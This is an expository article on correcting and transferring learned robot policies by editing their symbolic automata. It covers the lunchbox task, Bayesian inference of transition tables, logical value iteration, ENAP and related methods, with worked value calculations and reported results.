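# Correcting and transferring learned robot policies by editing their symbolic structure

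## Two-level robot policies and what it means to edit one

A policy is the rule or network a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Some learned policies have two levels. The upper level is a symbolic model, an explicit set of rules about the steps of a task and their order, which a person can read and change. The lower level is a low-level controller, which turns each step into motion. Editing such a policy means changing the symbolic model and leaving the controller as it is. If the two levels work together properly, the robot behaves differently without further training.

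*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in robotics towards end-to-end design, in which one trained model maps sensor readings directly to actions. Prominent examples are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. The opposite approach is a pipeline with separate components for perception, planning and control. A two-level policy falls somewhere between the two, because an algorithm learns the rules from data but engineers decide beforehand what form the rules will take.

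### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person or a program doing a task. For example, a teacher might move the robot's arms through the task while the robot records their positions. Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, turns these recordings into a policy.

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) divides imitation learning methods into three families. Behaviour cloning trains a network to output the expert's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates a reward that would explain the expert's choices, then computes a policy that maximises it. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the policy against a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

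In *Learning and planning with logical automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) argued that a policy trained to imitate one task needs new expert data before it can do another, and that most methods assume experts make no mistakes. They proposed a policy with editable rules to address both problems. In one small test task, a robot arm must pick up either a sandwich or a burger and drop it in a lunchbox, then do the same with a banana, all without touching an obstacle.

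### The lunchbox as a decision problem

The standard mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in; Araki and colleagues represented the workspace as an 18-by-7 grid, which has 126 squares. The actions are the robot's choices, here moves to any of the eight neighbouring squares. The transition function T(s′ | s, u) gives the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′. The reward function assigns high numbers to outcomes the designer wants and low numbers to outcomes the designer does not want. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.35 when it is ten steps away and about 0.12 when it is twenty steps away, so a robot that maximises the discounted total will take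 the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

Imitation learning uses this model, often without the reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a shift in focus from maximising reward to replicating the expert.

For the lunchbox task, the state must include more than the robot's square. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A robot standing beside the lunchbox should step towards it if it is holding a sandwich and walk away if its hand is empty, but its square is the same in both cases. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019), compared its method with a planner that had no record of progress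 through the task. That planner failed all 1,000 of its simulated runs at the lunchbox task. In an easier task, milk first and then cereal, it followed the right order in 39% of runs and went only to the cereal in 34%.

### Propositions, stages and the transition table

The missing information comes from a finite-state automaton, a set of task stages with rules for moving between them. The rules depend on propositions, which are named true-or-false statements about the world. Four propositions advance the lunchbox task: a (the robot has picked up the sandwich), b (it has picked up the burger), c (it has picked up the banana), and d (it has dropped whatever it was holding into the box). A fifth, o, is true when the robot hits an obstacle, and e stands for an empty square.

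In the table below, each row is a current stage, each column is a proposition, and each entry is the next stage if that proposition is true.

| Current stage | a (sandwich) | b (burger) | c (banana) | d (drop in box) | o (obstacle) | e (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0: start | S1 | S1 | S0 | S0 | trap | S0 |
| S1: sandwich or burger in hand | S1 | S1 | S1 | S2 | trap | S1 |
| S2: first item packed | S2 | S2 | S3 | S2 | trap | S2 |
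| S3: banana in hand | S3 | S3 | S3 | goal | trap | S3 |

The goal and the trap lead only to themselves. A robot that touches an obstacle therefore cannot recover, whatever it does afterwards.

In the model's full transition table, each entry is a set of probabilities, one for each possible next stage. TM(f′ | f, p) is the probability that the next stage is f′ when the current stage is f and proposition p is true. With six stages and six propositions, the lunchbox table holds 216 numbers. In the ideal version, 36 of them are 1 and the rest are 0. A table learned from data can hold fractions, for example where demonstrators sometimes broke a rule.

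The same task also fits on one line of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Besides the ordinary signs for "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "and" (∧), it has ♦ for "eventually", □ for "always" and U for "until". The lunchbox rule is

♦((a ∨ b) ∧ ♦(d ∧ ♦(c ∧ ♦d))) ∧ □¬o

The formula requires the robot to eventually pick up the sandwich or the burger, later make a drop into the box, later pick up the banana, and later make another drop. The robot must also never touch an obstacle. "Until" is useful for permissions. For example, "¬door U key" keeps the robot out of a doorway until it has the key. The lunchbox formula allows the robot to reach for the banana too early, but doing so achieves nothing, which is why the first row of the table has S0 under c.

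Araki and colleagues used formulas like this one to produce their demonstrations. Software turned each formula into an automaton, and a shortest-path algorithm computed the "expert" trajectories. The learning algorithm was not given the formula and had to infer the automaton from the trajectories. The experts were therefore programs that were given the exact rule, and their demonstrations were more orderly than those of a person using a joystick.

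### Joining the table to the map

The table doesn't include the banana's location and the grid doesn't include what the robot has already packed, so a proposition map M links them by assigning to each square the one proposition that is true there. Tying propositions to squares is a considerable simplification. It relies on the arm's pre-programmed grasp, which runs whenever the hand comes near the banana, so "the robot has grasped the banana" reduces to "the hand is at the banana's square".

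With the map in place, the grid and the automaton multiply into a single larger MDP, whose states are pairs of a square and a stage. The lunchbox has 126 × 6 = 756 of them. One can picture six copies of the grid stacked like the floors of a building. The robot walks about on one floor until it reaches a square whose proposition changes the stage, and then carries on from the same square on another floor. In symbols,

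P(s′, f′ | s, f, u) = T(s′ | s, u) · TM(f′ | f, M(s′))

where the first factor is the move across the floor and the second is the change of floor. A planning algorithm then finds the best action for every pair, and beside the lunchbox that action can differ from floor to floor.

Rewards in this combined problem depend only on the stage, and are positive for the goal and negative for the trap. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. A lunchbox robot rewarded for each grasp could go wrong in the same way. Here the table sets the order of the steps, so the intermediate ones don't need rewards.

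### From learned automata to editable ones

Researchers built task automata from demonstrations before this line of work made editing a goal. In 2013 Niekum, Chitta and colleagues, in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, taught a two-armed PR2 robot to screw a leg into a small table. Their algorithm cut eight demonstrations into segments, grouped similar movements and linked the groups into an automaton, which the robot used to choose its next movement. A group centred on MIT later made editability an explicit aim. In a workshop poster, *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2018) set the goal of a high-level policy that an operator could easily modify for similar tasks. The full paper of 2019 tested this on a real arm, but its training data had to include the current stage at every time step. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues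 (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, removed that requirement, which they admitted was almost equivalent to knowing the automaton in advance. The 2021 article combined the 2019 and 2020 papers and added experiments. In 2026 Pan, Luo and colleagues, in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, recovered automata from records of what a robot saw and did, including a step back to an earlier stage after a failed insertion.

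In the MIT group's 2020 paper, "interpretable" and "manipulable" have narrow meanings. A policy is interpretable if an automaton defines the relations between its high-level actions, and manipulable if a person can predictably change its behaviour by editing the automaton's transitions. The first definition concerns the form of the model, so a policy can satisfy it even if no one has ever understood those transitions.

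### Correction and transfer

Suppose someone changes one entry of the lunchbox table so that picking up the burger in S0 leads back to S0. Picking up the burger no longer advances the task, so the planner will send the arm to the sandwich. Whether this edit is a correction or a transfer depends on what the person originally wanted. If the task was always to pack a sandwich and careless demonstrators sometimes packed burgers, the edit is a correction, because it removes a mistake in the task the policy was trained for. If the demonstrations were fine and today's lunch is for somebody who dislikes burgers, the edit is a zero-shot transfer, because the robot takes on a new task without new demonstrations or further training.

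A correction succeeds if it removes the mistake and preserves the rest of the original task, while a transfer succeeds if the robot completes a task it never saw anyone do. "Zero-shot" transfer has a limit, because Araki and colleagues in 2019 defined the new goal as one in the same space of states and actions. An edit can therefore rearrange sandwich, burger and banana freely, but it can't include an apple until someone has added a proposition for apples, put it on the map and given the arm a way to grasp one.

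### Editing and its alternatives

The most natural way to fix a robot trained by example is to show it another example. In the table-assembly work of Niekum and colleagues, the user pressed a button when the robot went wrong and guided it through the rest of the task. The algorithm then segmented all the old and new recordings from scratch and rebuilt the automaton. Two such corrections raised the robot's successes from seven to nine in ten trials. The teacher cannot directly control the form of the new automaton. But a demonstration can add a new movement, which a change to the transitions cannot. One of the two corrections taught the robot to pull a distant table leg closer before gripping it properly. *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, by Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, presents an intermediate approach, an algorithm that uses corrective demonstrations to change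 the structure of an existing automaton.

Retraining means running the learning procedure again, on other data or towards another objective. For the 2021 method, this took from about 1.4 hours on the simplest grid task to about seven and a half days on the hardest. Araki and colleagues also contrast their method with one by Rhinehart and colleagues, in which a person changes the objective and the system must optimise the policy again. The difference is smaller than it looks, because their own planner also has to recompute the robot's actions after an edit, although the edit requires no new data or further learning.

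Changing the prompt takes even less work. Many learned policies accept a task specification along with their observations, and a user of a vision-language-action model can type a different instruction. This changes an input but not the rule inside the network that connects input to action. The user finds out what the new wording does by trying it, whereas with a table the user can at least work out beforehand which stage should follow which.

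Editing a transition table is similar to changing network weights directly. In the 2019 system, the table was itself a block of trainable numbers, which gradient descent adjusted along with the others. Unlike the others, each number in the table is tied to a stage and a proposition, so a person knows what it stands for, and the planner uses it to choose actions. Without that use by the planner, editing the table doesn't change the robot's behavior. The same paper included a comparison network that learned a transition table but planned without it, and the network kept attempting the old task after the researchers edited that table.

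## How the symbolic model is learned from demonstrations

Without the stage labels that the 2019 system needed, an algorithm must infer from the arm's movements alone how many stages the task has, which propositions move the robot between them, and which stage is worth reaching. In their 2021 article, Araki and colleagues treated this as statistical inference. They described how an expert following hidden rules would produce trajectories, then searched for the rules that best explained the demonstrated ones.

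### What the algorithm knows and what it infers

Each demonstration is a list of squares and the expert's action at each one. The algorithm also receives the proposition map for that environment, which marks the squares that hold the sandwich, the banana and the obstacles. It is also given the effect of every action on the arm's position, the discount factor and the arm's exact position at each step. It must learn the number of stages F, the transition table TM and the reward R for each stage.

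Software placed the objects and obstacles at random in each training environment, so a rule such as "go to the top left corner, then to the middle" may fit one lunchbox layout but will fail on the next. The rule "sandwich, then box" fits every layout.

A decision problem in which part of the state is out of sight is a partially observable Markov decision process. Here the square is visible and the stage is not. Araki and colleagues combined this process with a planner to form a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes over time and affects what an observer can see. Their model generates a demonstration in five steps:

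1. Draw a number of stages, F.
2. Draw a transition table TM for that many stages, and a reward for each stage.
3. Run a planner, logical value iteration, on the table, the rewards and the map. The result is a policy π, which gives the probability of each action for every pair of square and stage.
4. Draw an action from π, move the arm and look up the proposition at the new square.
5. Draw the next stage from the table's entry for the current stage and that proposition, then go back to step 4.

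An observer sees the squares s and the actions u but not the stages f. To find the probability of a demonstration under some candidate rules, one therefore adds up over every sequence of stages that could lie behind it:

P(demonstration | TM, R) = Σ over stage sequences of ∏ₜ π(uₜ | sₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁) · TM(fₜ | fₜ₋₁, M(sₜ))

The first factor is the probability of the expert's action, and the second is the probability of the change of stage. The arm always moves as intended, so its motion adds no further factor.

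If picking up the burger achieves nothing in a candidate table, a planner using that table would always send the arm to the sandwich. A demonstration in which the expert heads for the burger is therefore very unlikely under that table. The same demonstration is likely under a table in which either item works, so the algorithm shifts probability towards that one. Each such comparison requires running the planner, which is probably one reason training is slow.

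### The objective and the priors

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rules before any data, and combines it with the demonstrations to give a posterior, the distribution after the data. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute here. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, whose adjustable parameters the algorithm tunes until q is as close to the posterior as it can get. Araki and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under q and equals zero only when q and p are identical:

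L = KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the posterior, and both p and q are distributions over the table, the rewards and the probabilities of the different numbers of stages. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of q, which are marked with hats: α̂ for the number of stages, β̂ for the table and γ̂ for the rewards. The same letters without hats are the parameters of the priors. At the end, the algorithm picks the number of stages with the most weight in α̂ and plans with the table and rewards for that number of stages.

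*Additional Investigations of Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full model, which puts no limit on the number of stages in a task. In practice, Araki and colleagues capped the number at twice the number of propositions, because they assumed that one proposition rarely causes more than two different changes of stage, as the main 2020 paper explains. The lunchbox task has six propositions, so the algorithm considers automata with four to twelve stages. The table for the largest automaton has 864 entries.

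The priors supply much of this content. They give every automaton one start, one goal and one trap, with a positive reward for the goal and a negative reward for the trap. They also favour tables whose entries are close to 0 or 1, a goal and a trap that lead only to themselves, obstacles that lead to the trap, and empty squares that leave the stage unchanged.

In the lunchbox table, the priors favor the right answer for 20 of the 36 pairs of a stage and a proposition before the algorithm processes any demonstrations. These are the 12 pairs in the goal and trap rows, plus the 8 pairs in the obstacle and empty columns of the other four rows. The remaining 16 pairs concern the sandwich, the burger, the banana and the drop into the box, and only five of them move the task forward. These five define the lunch-packing task, so the algorithm still has to learn the important part, but it doesn't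 have to learn from the demonstrations alone that some squares are forbidden.

### A starting point from spectral learning

Variational inference improves a guess in small steps and can get stuck at a poor solution that no small step improves. Araki and colleagues found that transition tables were especially prone to this, so they also used spectral learning to produce a reasonable first guess, which they added as another prior.

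Spectral learning uses only the order of propositions, not the squares where they occur. In a small example from the 2020 paper, a robot must visit a and then b on a three-by-three grid. A trajectory that crosses an empty square, reaches a, crosses another empty square and reaches b becomes the string "eaeb". The algorithm counts how often each string occurs and enters the frequencies in a Hankel matrix, whose rows are possible beginnings of a string and whose columns are possible endings. If 9 of 100 demonstrations give "eaeb", 9/100 appears in row "ea", column "eb", and again in row "eae", column "b".

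This arrangement is useful because two beginnings that leave the robot at the same stage have the same possible futures, so their rows are proportional to each other. The number of linearly independent rows, called the rank of the matrix, therefore equals the number of stages. Factoring the matrix into two smaller ones of that rank gives the weights of an automaton. Araki and colleagues found that the error of this calculation fell by one or two orders of magnitude in all seven of their test domains when the assumed number of stages reached the true number. They used that drop as the prior for F.

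The resulting weights need not add up to one, so they are not probabilities and cannot serve as the final table. Spectral learning also cannot learn about obstacles. Its only data are strings, and the letter o never occurs in them because experts never touch an obstacle.

The full model has such data because its input also includes the squares. When an expert takes a detour around an obstacle, a table in which obstacles are harmless predicts the straight path and gives the detour a low probability. Araki and colleagues cite this as an advantage over methods that learn from proposition strings alone. However, their experiments all use the obstacle prior, so they don't show how much the algorithm would learn from the detours alone.

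### Results in seven domains

Araki and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. In three of them, the robot visits two, three or four places in order on a small grid. The fourth is the lunchbox task. In the cabinet task, the robot checks whether a cabinet is locked, fetches the key if necessary and opens it. In the driving task, a car should keep to the right lane, wait at red lights until they turn green and reach a goal. In the dungeon task, four keys open four doors on the way to a goal.

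The baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries memory from one time step to the next but has no explicit rules. A run succeeds if it satisfies the task's temporal-logic formula.

| Domain | Demonstrations, automaton method | Demonstrations, LSTM | Test success, automaton method | Test success, LSTM | Training time, automaton method (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
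| Grid, two goals | 500 | 15,000 | 99.97% | 64.00% | 1.35 |
| Grid, three goals | 600 | 10,000 | 99.33% | 98.90% | 4.04 |
| Grid, four goals | 500 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 98.55% | 5.89 |
| Lunchbox | 500 | 9,000 | 99.94% | 82.44% | 3.94 |
| Cabinet | 550 | 6,000 | 100% | 89.58% | 33.24 |
| Driving | 500 | 6,000 | 100% | 58.60% | 13.77 |
| Dungeon | 800 | 6,000 | 100% | 0% | 179.97 |

The LSTM had 7.5 to 30 times as many demonstrations and still did worse everywhere, though the difference was under two percentage points on two of the grids. On the two-goal grid, it succeeded in 88.8% of training environments but only 64% of new ones, so it had partly memorised the layouts. Araki and colleagues suspect this happened because the grid had more obstacles. In driving, it succeeded about 58.5% of the time in both training and test environments, so it had not fitted the demonstrations well. In the dungeon,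 where a run can take 60 steps, it completed no runs.

These gaps reflect more than the value of an automaton. The automaton method also had the priors, the spectral starting point and a planner with an exact model of the arm's motion, while the LSTM had to learn its behaviour from examples. The demonstrations also suited the method, because they came from the kind of automata it searches for, on grids with exactly one proposition per square. A closer comparison is the 2019 planner without stages, which failed every lunchbox run.

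The method needs fewer demonstrations but takes considerable computing time. The hours in the last column are for a desktop processor with one graphics card. The learning has to run only once if people can then edit the learned table for many related tasks, which requires the table to contain the rules they think it does.

### Learned rules that were not the intended ones

In five of the seven domains, the learned table closely matched the one behind the demonstrations. It differed in the driving and dungeon domains, although the method's test success rate was 100% in both.

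The intended driving table has a separate stage for waiting at a red light, which the car enters at a red light and leaves at a green one. In the learned table, the car must reach a green light before it can finish. Every demonstration passed a green light before the goal, so the data contained no evidence against this requirement. The car still stops at red lights, but it does so because the light will turn green and let it meet the requirement. A red light also moves the car to a copy of the start stage with a lower reward, and driving in the left lane tends to lead to the same stage.

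Araki and colleagues point out that this table is still readable. They did not test what happens when someone edits it, but its structure implies that the car could never complete the task on a road without traffic lights. An editor might fix this by letting the car reach the goal directly from the start stage. That would also remove the car's main reason for waiting at red lights, so the editor would have to add a proper red-light rule too. The left lane and red lights share a stage, so raising that stage's reward to make the left lane more acceptable would also reduce the red-light penalty.

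In the dungeon, the intended rule is that the robot may go through a door only if it has the matching key. The layout forces the robot to take the keys in the order A, D, B, C, so every demonstration follows that order. The algorithm learned this sequence (key A, door A, key D, door D and so on to the goal) instead of the intended rule. The sequence takes nine stages besides the goal and the trap, while the intended automaton needs five. Araki and colleagues call the result a valid set of rules that is easy to interpret, which is true for this one dungeon.

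The difference is larger for an editor, although this too is an untested inference. In the intended table, a person can make door B available by changing a permission. In the learned table, door B is one stage in a sequence, so skipping it requires reconnecting the stages before and after it. If a new dungeon offered key B first, picking it up would not reliably count as progress, because the learned table includes only key A's effect at the start stage. The learned table also has no rule against trying a door without its key, because the demonstrators never did so and no prior like the one for obstacles covers doors.

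Many columns in the dungeon table are nearly blank. The published diagrams show the weights β̂ rather than the probabilities, so a nearly blank column means that the algorithm has little evidence about what should happen, not that nothing will happen. Anyone planning an edit that sends the robot into such a situation should fill in the column first.

The test runs did not expose either problem because the test environments had the same regularities as the training environments. Finding the problems required reading the tables. An LSTM could have learned the same accidental rule, but there would have been no table to read to find it.

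### Learning without a given vocabulary

The method described so far needs a person to name the propositions and mark where each one is true, which is manageable on a grid but much harder with camera images. Pan and colleagues designed their system, Emergent Neural Automaton Policies (ENAP), to find its own symbols.

ENAP passes each camera image and the arm's position through an encoder, a network that turns them into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups similar lists, without needing the number of groups in advance, and each group becomes a symbol. The same symbol can occur at different points in a task, so a second, recurrent network summarises the history of symbols and actions up to each moment. It is trained to make successive summaries similar while the symbol stays the same and different when the symbol changes. ENAP treats two moments as the same stage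 if their summaries are similar enough.

ENAP then builds an automaton with an extended version of Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*. In L*, two histories belong to the same state exactly when every possible continuation has the same outcome after both. The classical algorithm tests this by querying a teacher, who reports the outcome of any sequence and gives a counterexample when a proposed automaton is wrong. Recorded demonstrations don't show the outcomes of sequences nobody performed, so ENAP looks up what happened after similar histories. It then checks whether the automaton can reproduce the demonstrations. If one doesn't fit, ENAP adds the failing part and tries again.

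Pan and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a four-by-four grid with two demonstrations. Both follow the same path to square 9, where one goes down and the other goes right, and they meet again at square 14. The first automaton covers only the opening moves. After three rounds of counterexamples, the automaton has a shared beginning, a fork and a point where the two routes rejoin.

The finished automaton is a probabilistic Mealy machine, in which the output depends on both the current stage and the current symbol. The output is the average of the actions that demonstrators took in that situation. This average is too coarse for fine work such as inserting a peg, so another network adds a correction:

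action = average action + correction(stage, encoded observation, average action)

Because gradients cannot pass through the clustering step, ENAP alternates between extracting an automaton from the current encoder and, with that automaton fixed, training the encoder and the correction network.

Pan and colleagues compared ENAP with other imitation methods in simulation, using about 400 demonstrations per task. ENAP stacked two cubes successfully in 76.0% of runs, compared with 73.6% for the best other method, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty. It inserted a peg successfully in 63.2% of runs, compared with 53.1% for the best other method. ENAP had 23 million parameters, while π₀, a vision-language-action model that did slightly worse than the best other method on both tasks, had about 3.3 billion.

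An automaton was also extracted from FLOWER, an existing vision-language-action model. Success on a fixed sequence of five subtasks rose from 90.6% to 96.8%. On a harder sequence, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, it rose from 15.9% to 28.2%, with about 40% fewer parameters.

On a real arm, with about 25 demonstrations per task, ENAP scored 88% at stacking Lego, 94% at sorting cans and 94% at moving a clothes hanger. A fine-tuned version of π₀.₅, a newer model in the π₀ family, scored 59%, 76% and 65% on the same tasks. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because each task probably had only about 17 trials, since all six unrounded figures are multiples of 1/17.

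These results measure performance, and Pan and colleagues did not test human edits. Their automaton would probably be harder to edit than the lunchbox table. Its symbols are numbered clusters, and a GPT language model generated labels such as "Hold" from representative examples, so a label can be wrong even if the automaton works well. With six starting positions for a Lego brick, ENAP formed three branches, grouping positions that looked alike in the camera images. A person who wanted different behaviour for two positions in the same branch would have no separate entry to change.

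The branches are also difficult to control. When the Lego task forks, the correction network steers the arm one way or the other, and the automaton then moves to the stage that matches the camera image. Deleting one branch would not necessarily stop the arm from going that way. The correction network would also receive combinations of stage and image that were absent from its training data.

The automaton also depends on the encoder and the threshold for "similar enough". Pan and colleagues obtained different automata for the same peg task from different encoders. They judge an abstraction by how well the resulting policy performs, which is sensible for control but doesn't ensure that a person would recognise the stages or want to change them.

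### Rules learned by trial and reward

Other methods learn editable rules from the robot's own attempts, which include failures that an expert's demonstrations leave out. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues trained agents this way in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). As in the lunchbox work, a person supplies the vocabulary, here a list of events the agent can detect. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on a decoration, which would break it and end the attempt.

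The agent records the events of each attempt and whether it reached the goal, hit a dead end or stopped partway. A logic-learning program called ILASP looks for the smallest automaton that accepts the successful records, rejects the dead ends and neither accepts nor rejects the unfinished ones. The agent uses this automaton to guide further learning, and ILASP runs again whenever a new attempt contradicts it. Agents that learned their automata this way eventually earned about as much reward as agents that had a handmade one from the start.

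Because the agent does break decorations, the records contain direct evidence that decorations are forbidden, and the method needs no equivalent of the obstacle prior. The same process could correct an accidental rule like the one about green lights, once an attempt reached the goal without passing a green light. But no such attempt will occur if every road in the training world has a traffic light. Learning from failures also requires a setting where failures are acceptable, usually a simulator.

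Even the smallest automaton can contain conditions that an editor could misread. In the coffee task, one rule leads to failure if the agent is on a decoration and not at the coffee. The second condition is there because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require that no two rules apply at once, and without it this rule could overlap with the one for picking up coffee. An editor who took the condition literally might conclude that decorations next to the coffee machine are safe to step on.

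*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) learns a logic program, a list of if-then rules that choose an action directly, using a network with one layer of "and" nodes followed by one layer of "or" nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, where 1 stands for true and −1 for false, then adds a bias that depends on the weights. For an "and" node with two inputs of weight 6, the bias is −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. If only one is true, the total is 0 − 6 = −6, which counts as false. With a bias of +6, the same node computes "or". Because these are ordinary numerical operations, standard reinforcement learning can train the network.

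After training, the algorithm removes connections that make no difference and rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, so that every node corresponds to a rule. In a simulated corridor with three doors, the agent saw a three-by-three patch of grid in front of it, and an extra network turned the patch into true-or-false features that nobody had defined beforehand. The agent learned to finish the corridor in 26 of 32 training runs, and 25 of those runs produced a working logic program. Baugh and colleagues later edited one of these programs.

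Rounding caused the one failure. An action depended on three conditions with weights of about 1.3, 0.8 and 4.3, so a weak condition could not trigger it alone. Rounding made all three weights equal, and in one situation the program chose two actions at once. The effect was milder in a simplified game of blackjack, where converting the network to a probabilistic logic program lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi task, Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that trained the network directly, so they trained it to copy an ordinary neural network. The rounded version then failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions.

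The lunchbox planner uses the learned table itself, so there is no comparable gap between the model it learns and the model it plans with. With Neural DNF-MT, anyone editing the rules should first run the unedited program and compare it with the trained network, because a fault caused by rounding can otherwise look like a result of the edit.

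## How an edit to the rules reaches the robot's actions

Redirecting the burger entry in the lunchbox table changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Logical value iteration, the planner that Araki and colleagues introduced in 2019, then computes different actions from the edited table. It extends value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best action in every state of a known Markov decision process.

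### Logical value iteration

The value of a state is the discounted total of rewards the robot can expect from there if it always takes the best action. Value iteration starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere, and improves it by repeatedly looking one step ahead. The logical version keeps a value for every pair of square s and stage f. Each round, as Araki and colleagues set it out in the 2021 article, consists of an action update, a choice update and a stage update:

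Q(s, f, u) ← R(f) + γ · Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, u) · V(s′, f)

V̂(s, f) ← max over u of Q(s, f, u)

V(s, f) ← Σ over f′ of TM(f′ | f, M(s)) · V̂(s, f′)

The action update calculates the value of each action u by adding the reward for the current stage to the discounted value of the square the action leads to. The choice update keeps the value of the best action. These two updates are ordinary value iteration within each stage, and they pass no values between stages.

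The stage update carries value between stages. For each square, it uses the proposition true there to look up the possible next stages in the transition table, then averages the square's values in those stages, weighted by their probabilities. At an empty square the stage stays the same, so the value does too. At the burger's square in S0, when the robot's hand is empty, the original table leads to S1, so the square takes on its S1 value and the robot has a reason to go there.

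An edit to the table affects the calculation only through the stage update. It first changes the value of the squares where the edited proposition is true. The next action update carries the change to neighbouring squares, and the change spreads by one square per round until the values settle. In the lunchbox task, each round computes 126 × 6 × 8 = 6,048 action values. In 2019, Araki and colleagues noted that this computation scales poorly with the number of states and actions, and listed this as a problem for future work.

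In the 2019 experiments, the comparison network that ignored edits to its table had no stage update and instead passed value between stages through separate learned weights. When Araki and colleagues trained it directly to pack the banana first, it succeeded in 90.6% of 1,000 simulated runs, so it could learn the task. When they trained it on the original task and then edited its table to put the banana first, it succeeded in 1.1% of runs, compared with 95.0% for logical value iteration after the same edit. The network chose the sandwich first 58% of the time when the edited table allowed only the sandwich as the first item, and the burger 43% of the time when the table allowed only the burger. These shares add up to about 100%, as one would expect if the edits had no effect.

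### A corridor with a sandwich and a burger

A small example shows the whole calculation. A corridor has four cells, with a sandwich in cell 1, a burger in cell 4 and the robot in cell 3. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right, and at either end it can only move back. The task has a start stage and a goal stage, and reaching either item takes the robot from the start stage to the goal stage. The robot then stays in the goal stage and earns a reward of 1 per step. Every other reward is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

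In the goal stage, every cell is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The stage update copies this value to cells 1 and 4 in the start stage, because both items lead to the goal. From cell 3, moving right reaches the burger in one step and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving left leads to cell 2, which is worth 9 because it is one step from the sandwich. That makes moving left worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot goes right.

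Now someone edits the table so that the burger leads from the start stage back to the start stage. Cell 4 no longer receives the 10. A robot standing there would have to walk three cells to the sandwich, so the cell is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Moving right from cell 3 is now worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561, while moving left is still worth 8.1, so the robot now moves left from cell 3 instead of right.

| Value in the start stage | Cell 1 (sandwich) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (burger) |
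|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| After the edit | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

The planner computed the new action in cell 3 from the editor's change to the rule about burgers, without any instruction for that cell. It would do the same in a corridor of any length.

Moving right keeps most of its value because a robot that visits the burger can still come back for the sandwich. The edit makes the burger useless without forbidding it. To forbid it, the editor would redirect the burger to a trap. If the trap carries a reward of −1 per step, its value is −10, and moving right from cell 3 is worth −9. The choice between these edits matters most when the burger lies on the way to the sandwich, because the robot would walk past a useless burger but would have no acceptable route if the burger were forbidden.

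A small change to a probability may not visibly affect the robot's behaviour. Suppose the burger leads to the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot in the start stage, from which it can step away and try again. Moving right is then worth about 8.32, so the robot still goes to the burger. It turns round only when the probability falls below about 0.63. Unchanged behaviour after a small edit therefore doesn't show that the planner isn't using the table.

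### When an editor can predict the effect

An edit has the expected effect only if the planner's model of motion, the proposition map and the robot's sensed position are all correct, and the planner runs again after the edit. The corridor shows what can go wrong when one of these conditions fails.

Suppose the robot uses the edited table to keep track of its stage but still follows the old plan. It moves right to reach the burger, which no longer counts, so it remains in the start stage. In that stage, the old plan sends it left from cell 4 to cell 3 and right again from cell 3, so it moves back and forth between the two cells forever.

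If the planner does run again but a box now blocks the way from cell 3 to cell 2, the robot pushes against the box indefinitely. The plan assigns one action to each pair of cell and stage, so a robot that fails to move stays in the same cell and stage and repeats the same action. If the map swaps the sandwich and the burger, the robot follows the edited rule but collects the wrong food. In both cases the values and the table look correct, so an editor who checks only the symbolic model will not find the fault.

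An edit can also make the task impossible. If both items lead back to the start stage, every cell there has a value of 0, and the planner has no basis for choosing between actions. An editor can check for this by looking for a path through the table from the start to the goal.

A reader can tell from the table alone what counts as progress, but may not be able to predict what the robot will do. Under the original corridor table, a robot in cell 3 goes for the burger, while one in cell 2 goes for the sandwich. Someone who wants a particular item has to specify it in the rules, because otherwise the layout determines which item the robot goes for.

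### Planning with whole skills

Logical value iteration needs a finite set of squares, but the joints of a robot arm move continuously. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by planning with options, which are learned skills that each run until they reach a subgoal, such as moving the hand to the sandwich. A meta-policy chooses between options, taking into account the current stage of the automaton.

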